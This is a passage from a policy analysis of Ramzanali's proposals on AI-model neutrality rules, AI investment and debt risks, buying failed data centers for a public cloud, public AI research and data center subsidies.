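This history supports the authors' preference for an act of Congress. They consider three other routes, but expect an FTC regulation to end up in court, antitrust lawsuits to take too long, and companies to have little reason to make voluntary commitments.

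### Three test cases

Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. They are probably right, since Anthropic was still serving other coding agents and Kaplan's explanation had nothing to do with fraud or security. But Anthropic could have argued that a startup about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to an independent one, because the bill deals with customers tied to the model company and doesn't mention customers tied to its competitors. If Ramzanali and Rajan's reading prevailed, Anthropic would have had to keep selling Claude to Windsurf even after OpenAI bought it.

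A volume discount would probably be lawful if the company published it and offered it to everyone who bought the same amount. It would be unlawful if the company set the threshold so that only a startup it had invested in could qualify. The neutrality rule is milder than the cloud bill, which would ban volume discounts altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI both give discounts to business customers, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, and the neutrality rule would still make them disclose the terms. Publishing the terms would help small customers negotiate, but because there are so few large sellers, it could also make it easier for those sellers to match each other's prices instead of undercutting them.

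Refusals on safety or capacity grounds are harder to judge. OpenAI gave such a reason for leaving Cursor, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. That reason may be sincere, but SpaceX also sells a competing model, Grok, and Cursor competes with OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. A regulator would have to decide which reason mattered. The bill is clearer about capacity. A company short of computing could limit its customers' use, but not in a way that favored its affiliates. Anthropic would have had to show that it applied the same limits to businesses like Windsurf.

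### The Brookings article and a digital regulator

Ramzanali developed the idea in May 2026 with Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Brookings Institution, 2026), they put more emphasis on copying and proposed banning model companies from using data that customers generate to build copycat products. They also called on state legislatures to act. They noted that Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans similar favoritism by large platforms, although the European Commission had recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

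The article warned that if SpaceX bought Cursor, Cursor and xAI would have a reason to favor each other. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, reported that by July Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division. But the move to reduce the choice of models on Cursor came from OpenAI, an outside supplier.

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali makes the neutrality rule part of a broader plan for utility-style regulation. He argues that chips, cloud computing and models resemble traditional utilities because people need them mainly to make other things, a few companies dominate each market, and entry is very expensive. For models, he suggests nondiscrimination and interoperability rather than the price controls that utility regulators have often used, but he doesn't explain what interoperability would require of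 a model company. He would let companies own both models and applications for now, because products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code combine the two and are central to innovation.

He also wants a new federal agency to enforce rules on privacy, competition and transparency in digital markets. He wrote his master's thesis on a privacy agency in 2021. A specialist agency would make the neutrality rule more practical if it could order a company to restore service during an investigation, because a startup that loses service on five days' notice can't wait for a lawsuit.

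### Objections

Critics argue that competition already protects startups, because a model company that mistreats its customers will lose them to a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which each temporary leader exploits its position and uses it to gain a lasting advantage. The record so far doesn't support the claim about lasting advantage. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 and about a quarter two years later. Kharazian found that the average price of model use fell 21 percent in a single month in autumn 2026, and that the share of businesses paying SpaceX's AI division rose from about 4 to 6 percent.

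However, falling prices don't help a startup that has to replace its main model within days, so sudden loss of access is a stronger argument for neutrality than price is. A minimum notice period would solve part of that problem with less burden than a neutrality rule. OpenAI offered Cursor 76 days' notice, the most their contract provided for, whereas Windsurf had five days.

Customers can also use open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines, so nobody can easily cut off their access. Menlo Ventures found that these models account for 19 percent of use but only 4 percent of spending, partly because they are cheap. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that open-weight models help competition. But on Ramp, the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic still accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, so many customers evidently don't see a cheaper model as an adequate replacement.

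Discrimination can also be hard to prove because a model company can answer a competitor's requests a little more slowly, rather than cutting off access, and blame heavy demand. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a narrower rule that addresses this problem. The rule would apply only to companies that regulators had identified as gatekeepers, based on evidence that customers depend on the model, would find it costly to switch, and compete with the company's own products.

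Auditors would then compare the service the company gives its own applications with the service it gives similar customers in the same region, at the same level of demand and on the same price plan. For example, they might investigate if, over a week, the slowest responses to outsiders were more than 15 percent slower than those to the company's own applications and the company had no documented reason. When a model chooses among outside tools or services, the company would also have to keep records showing whether business ties influenced the choice.

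This design is better in that it spares small companies and gives regulators something to measure. Besanson and Celani haven't tested it on a real model company, though, and some differences have innocent causes, such as an application running in the same data center as the model. Regulators would also need to identify the gatekeepers before a dispute like Windsurf's arose.

The remaining objection is that companies will invest less in models if they have to share the benefits with competitors. The Supreme Court made this argument in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), when it declined to use antitrust law to force a telephone company to give its rivals better access to its network. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule limits this effect by letting a company charge any price, as long as it treats similar customers alike. They argue that the rule would encourage investment in applications, but they don't estimate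 how much it would change investment in either applications or models. A company could also respond by keeping its best model for its own products, since it would then have no outside customers to discriminate against, and this would leave startups worse off than they are now.

No legislature appears to have taken up the rule. The closest federal bill in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, is the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, which concerns government purchases of cloud services and foundation models. Another bill, introduced in March 2026, would require large model developers to disclose how they train and test their models, but Alston Privacy describes its purpose as transparency rather than regulation.

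## A public cloud and public research after an AI crash

Ramzanali's cloud and neutrality proposals are meant for an AI industry that keeps growing. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali plans for a collapse in AI investment. He thinks Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, too hastily and too timidly, and he wants lawmakers to have bolder ideas ready next time. One of those ideas is for government to buy failed data centers and run them as a public cloud. (The industry uses that phrase for commercial services open to any customer, but Ramzanali means computing that government owns.)

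### Revenue and investment

Ramzanali says the AI industry has a math problem. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expect companies to invest $5 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years and estimate that the industry needs $650 billion in annual revenue to justify that investment. In 2025, OpenAI took in $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion, together less than 3 percent of the revenue needed.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. The target is for a whole industry that has spent $5 trillion, while the $17 billion is what two companies earned near the start of the spending. The $17 billion also excludes any revenue Google, Microsoft and Meta earn by adding AI to their existing products, which Ramzanali mentions but considers uncertain. The target is uncertain too. The consultants Bain & Company put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion a year, a figure that AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data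 Centers* gives for 2030.

Revenue and spending have risen quickly since 2025. The table uses Ramzanali's figures for the five companies he calls hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) and for the two AI developers.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | $379 billion | about $700 billion (forecast) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $17 billion | $38 billion (annual rate early in the year) |
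| Spending per dollar of revenue | $22 | $18 |

By early 2026, the gap had narrowed slightly as a ratio but had grown in dollars, from about $360 billion to $660 billion.

Later figures look better for the industry. Menlo Ventures estimated that the model companies' own coding agents bring in $24 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together earned from all sources in 2025. Synergy's figures imply that customers spent about $60 billion more on cloud computing in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase of $240 billion at an annual rate. If AI accounts for most of that increase, the industry may be about a third of the way to J.P. Morgan's target.

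The gap has probably narrowed a good deal since Ramzanali wrote, though it is still large. The cloud figure also makes the industry look healthier than it is, because AI developers pay for much of their computing with investors' money, and some of those investors are the cloud companies. Washington Monthly reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI missed its targets for new users and revenue, and that its chief financial officer was said to be worried about paying for future computing.

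Ramzanali accepts that he could be wrong. When Hendrix (2026) asked him in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* what gave him doubts, he named how quickly businesses adopt AI and pay for it, which is where the later figures are strongest.

### Circular financing and off-balance-sheet debt

Ramzanali also worries about the circular financing behind this construction, in which a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia, for example, owns part of OpenAI, which needs large numbers of Nvidia's chips. This makes Nvidia's sales look healthier than they would if OpenAI had to find all its money elsewhere. If OpenAI got into trouble, its suppliers would lose sales while their shares in OpenAI lost value.

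Suppliers have often lent money to customers. During the dot-com boom, the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco gave telecom companies more than $10 billion in financing to buy their products. Ramzanali thinks it is new for suppliers to buy shares in unprofitable customers on this scale, and he would ban the practice if it helped cause a crash.

Shares are safer than loans in one respect, because OpenAI doesn't have to repay its shareholders and so can't default on their investments. The ban would also need careful drafting. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Ramzanali suggested a bill saying that "you can't make equity investments in your customers." Read literally, that would stop a cloud company from buying shares in any startup that rents its servers.

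Debt is the greater danger, and his main example is Meta's data center in Louisiana. Meta had no long-term debt in 2021 and $59 billion by 2025. That total excludes the $27 billion cost of the Louisiana project, because Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a separate legal entity, called a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), to do the borrowing. The SPV borrowed against Meta's promise to buy from it, so neither the debt nor the data center appears on Meta's balance sheet. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, flagged the arrangement as a "critical audit matter" but approved it.

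The auditor and the press have both discussed the deal, but it is less clear who would bear the losses. Blue Owl works in private credit, or lending outside the public bond market, and much of the money for that lending comes from pension funds, insurers and retirement accounts. Ramzanali cites an estimate of at least $120 billion in data center debt held off technology companies' books, but he told Hendrix that he didn't know how much private credit had gone into data centers overall. He wants Congress to make companies disclose all data center financing, which seems worth doing whether or not a crash is coming.

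The hyperscalers look fairly secure. By Ramzanali's figures, they had $296 billion of long-term debt in 2025 and more than $350 billion in cash and other liquid assets. Alphabet's debt more than quadrupled in a year, from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion, but Microsoft's was lower than in 2021. Smaller companies are more exposed. CoreWeave, one of the "neoclouds" that specialize in renting out AI chips, had $14 billion of debt and only $5 billion of revenue in 2025, and nearly a third of the debt was due in 2026.

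### Two kinds of crash

Ramzanali describes two ways the boom could end. One is a sectoral bust like the dot-com crash of 2000, which mainly hurts technology companies and their investors. Hyperscalers stop building, neoclouds and construction firms fail, and companies cut staff and research. This would still be painful. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs in the dot-com crash, and the Nasdaq fell 80 percent and took 15 years to recover.

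In an economy-wide crash, the losses spread through the financial system as they did in 2008. Ramzanali told The Capitol Forum that the trigger could be the failure of a little-known special-purpose vehicle or neocloud. That would reveal how many banks, insurers and funds had lent to the same industry, and lenders would then cut off credit to unrelated businesses. He notes that AI-related investment accounted for more than 90 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, and that seven technology companies make up 35 percent of the stock market. A fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy over $20 trillion of household wealth.

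These figures show that a crash would hurt the whole economy, but not that it would unfold like the 2008 crisis. The $120 billion of off-balance-sheet debt is small compared with the roughly $10 trillion American households owed on their mortgages in 2008. Falling share prices and a halt to construction seem more likely than bad loans to spread the damage beyond the technology industry.

Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies or the financial firms that back them. He argues that governments rescue banks partly to protect depositors, and nobody has deposits at OpenAI. That is a good argument about OpenAI, but his worst case also includes failing insurers and investment funds, which hold ordinary people's savings. If the government did help a company, he would want the public to get something in return, such as shares.

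Ramzanali would rather direct help to workers. He proposes larger, longer-lasting unemployment payments that also cover gig workers, and an end to work requirements for food aid, Medicaid and other benefits. He prefers this to a universal basic income because a check for $2,000 or $3,000 would do little for someone who had lost a $100,000 salary. If job losses were very large, he would create a "Digital Works Progress Administration", named after a New Deal jobs program, to hire programmers and other office workers for government projects. He would also restrict workplace surveillance. He wants the Justice Department to prosecute any fraud that contributed to the crash, though he says there is no evidence of criminal fraud today.

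### Buying failed data centers

Ramzanali expects neoclouds and SPVs to fail first in an AI crash. If they became insolvent, their data centers could come up for sale at steep discounts, perhaps in court-ordered auctions. Under Ramzanali's public cloud plan, Congress would authorize two kinds of public institutions to buy them. These are federally funded research centers that already run computing facilities, chiefly the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and state computing programs such as Empire AI in New York. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes how New York pays for Empire AI's computing center in Buffalo while scientists at partner universities guide the technical decisions.

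Researchers could then use the machines through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation pilot program that gives researchers access to commercial and publicly funded computing. The plan's main strength is that government wouldn't have to create a new organization, because NAIRR already has a system for deciding who gets computing time and the national laboratories know how to run large machines.

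Ramzanali doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. The first difficulty is the chips, which lose value quickly and would keep losing it while a bankruptcy court decided what to do with them. The sale might not even include them. Neoclouds and similar companies have borrowed more than $20 billion against their chips, so a lender could take the chips and leave government to bid for an empty building with a power connection. That might still be worth buying, since buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, but the laboratories would have to equip it.

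India's experience shows the risk of choosing computing providers mainly on price. Its national AI program arranged access to more than 18,000 AI chips and gave priority to the lowest bidders. Sitaraman and Parek report complaints that this encouraged companies to offer chips near the end of their useful lives. Older chips do have uses, and Ramzanali suggests that existing data centers could become more useful for running finished models, which is often less demanding than training new ones.

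Running costs are the next problem. A cheap data center still needs electricity, repairs and skilled staff, and old chips generally use more power for the same amount of work. Congress would have to fund these costs every year, long after the crisis that justified the purchase.

Government would also have rivals at the auction. Ramzanali doesn't expect companies like Google or Nvidia to become insolvent, so the hyperscalers could buy the best sites and increase their market share. He warns public buyers not to push prices up. This is sensible because the money would go to the failed company's creditors, and a generous bid would amount to a bailout. But a buyer that won't raise its bid will often lose. Congress could give public buyers a right of first refusal, though he doesn't propose one.

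Renting computing capacity might be cheaper for the government than buying it. A crash would leave many data centers with spare capacity and push rents down. Ramzanali mentions in a footnote a proposal for companies to lease their excess computing to government-owned systems. The government would be able to use the machines without having to replace them. The best reason to buy is therefore independence from the large cloud companies rather than a low price.

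A plan that depends on a crash also would not help a university that is short of computing power now. Cloud spending was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, so there was no sign of a general glut.

### The wider argument for public AI

Ramzanali's colleagues had already argued for independence. Narechania and Sitaraman included a publicly owned cloud in their antimonopoly proposals. Sitaraman and Pascal went much further in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, calling for public data centers, models trained by government, organized public data and a large staff of AI experts inside government, alongside regulation of private AI companies.

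They argue that when a government has only a few suppliers, those suppliers can overcharge it or cut it off. Their example is Elon Musk's decision to withhold Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. They also think private companies neglect work that doesn't pay, including research on AI safety. By their standard, NAIRR is "not truly public" because it relies on AI companies to contribute computing.

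Sitaraman and Parek place NAIRR in a category they call outsourced provision. They say this is the fastest way to give the public access to AI but can strengthen companies that already dominate the market. A public option avoids this problem but requires heavy, sustained government spending. One of their examples is Japan's ABCI, a government computing system that both public researchers and businesses can use. Ramzanali's plan would move NAIRR partway from the American model toward the Japanese one. The plan is more modest than Sitaraman and Pascal's, since government would own data centers but wouldn't have to build its own models.

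Glenn Lockwood argues against Sitaraman and Pascal in detail in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business and previously worked on government supercomputing. He mainly objects that government can't hire the people it would need. It would have to pay some of them more than the president earns, and he thinks many would still dislike the slow pace and bureaucracy. He ridicules the idea that "more affordable mission-driven staff" could do work for which private companies pay so much.

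He also argues that government would waste money by duplicating what industry has built, and that its supercomputers are less reliable than commercial ones. He adds that when Congress fails to pass a budget, a government data center full of expensive chips could sit idle for days or weeks, which a private owner would never allow.

Sitaraman and Pascal answer some of this in their paper, saying that public AI would complement private AI and that hiring more technical staff is one of the plan's benefits. They cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as proof that government can do difficult technical work. Lockwood replies convincingly that no profitable moon-landing industry was competing with Apollo for the same engineers.

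He is less fair when he accuses them of ignoring the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, because they discuss AI programs at both. His underlying point is that these agencies already provide computing for science through partnerships with private companies. Contractors run the national laboratories, for instance, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the laboratories' computers.

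Ramzanali's version avoids several of these objections. It uses the laboratories that Lockwood praises, buys data centers that already exist, and isn't meant to compete with OpenAI. A crash might also help with hiring, since many engineers would be out of work, and the digital jobs program could direct some of them to the public cloud. But his version doesn't solve the budget problem, because a laboratory that bought several large data centers would depend on Congress for the money to keep them running.

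### Public research

Ramzanali expects that soon after a crash, companies will cut research with no quick commercial payoff. He wants government to keep that work going, but he doesn't say how much money it would need or which agency should spend it.

Ramzanali explains more fully what the research is for in *America Needs Better AI Ambitions* (Prabhakar and Ramzanali, 2025), an essay he wrote with Arati Prabhakar, his former director at the White House. The essay builds on AI Aspirations, a project they ran with government researchers in the last year of the Biden administration. They argue that companies left to themselves will mostly use AI to do the same things more efficiently, and they give three examples of what AI could achieve with government help.

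The most ambitious proposal concerns medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves about 50 new drugs a year, while thousands of rare diseases have no treatment. AI can already suggest promising molecules, but each one still has to go through clinical trials. Prabhakar and Ramzanali want models that predict safety and effectiveness well enough for the FDA to rely on them. Developers would need to train these models on data from past trials, including failed ones, but drug companies own this data and rarely share it. Government would pay for research, create ways to share the data and test the results. The FDA would change its procedures only in stages, after seeing very strong evidence.

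In education, they propose a federal seal of approval for AI tutoring tools that are safe, private and effective, and money for schools that can't afford them. In weather forecasting, an AI model can produce in seconds what a conventional model takes an hour or two to calculate. But the AI model needs observations from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and forecasters would have to test it thoroughly before millions of people relied on it.

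These are good examples of work that companies are unlikely to finish alone, but a public cloud would be of limited help. Drug research does need a lot of computing, but cheap data centers wouldn't remove the main obstacles to this work, which are access to data, the need for careful testing, and schools without money or trained teachers.

In the essay, Prabhakar and Ramzanali accuse the Trump administration of destroying the agencies that this work depends on. They write that the health department had removed 20,000 employees, the Education Department had lost half its staff, and NOAA had lost as many as 1,300 people. They also criticize cuts to research funding but give no amounts. The staff losses support their claim that agencies are less able to test and supervise AI, but these losses are a poor measure of how much research the government still funds. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali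 acknowledges that both Trump and Biden made AI for science a priority, citing Trump's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission.

### Data center subsidies

Ramzanali would also end government subsidies for building data centers. He and Sitaraman argued for this in "No Handouts for Data Centers", and the crash paper repeats the argument. About forty states offer subsidies, and each has a reason to outbid its neighbors. In Missouri, a company that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales and use taxes on the project. For comparison, Ramzanali told Hendrix that his parents' ice cream shop in San Antonio employs eight people.

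Local governments can still benefit from data centers. Loudoun County in Virginia collects $1.4 billion a year in taxes from them. But Ramzanali argues that the same residents lose money as state taxpayers, because the state loses $2 billion in revenue by his figures. (The published transcript says Louisiana, apparently a slip for Virginia.) AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* reports that states that have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents for every dollar of sales tax exemption. AI Now campaigns against the industry's expansion, and only a few states have done the calculation, but the finding supports his view that the exemptions are a bad bargain.

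States provide most of these subsidies, though Trump added federal support with a 2025 executive order that encouraged agencies to offer loans, grants, tax incentives and access to federal land. Biden had also issued an order supporting data centers, but with fewer subsidies. Ramzanali calls the state tax breaks a possible "slow bailout" because they move costs from companies to taxpayers without a vote in Congress. Some states are reconsidering these breaks. In early 2026, the governor of Illinois proposed suspending that state's incentives, and Virginia's legislature debated ending its exemption.

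Ramzanali wants Congress to stop all state and local subsidies, at least until it has debated a national policy. This is in tension with his defense of state AI laws, where he objected to Congress overriding the states. But the case for a national rule is stronger for subsidies, because a state that ends its subsidy alone may lose the project to a neighbor. He doesn't explain how Congress would impose such a rule on the states' own tax systems.
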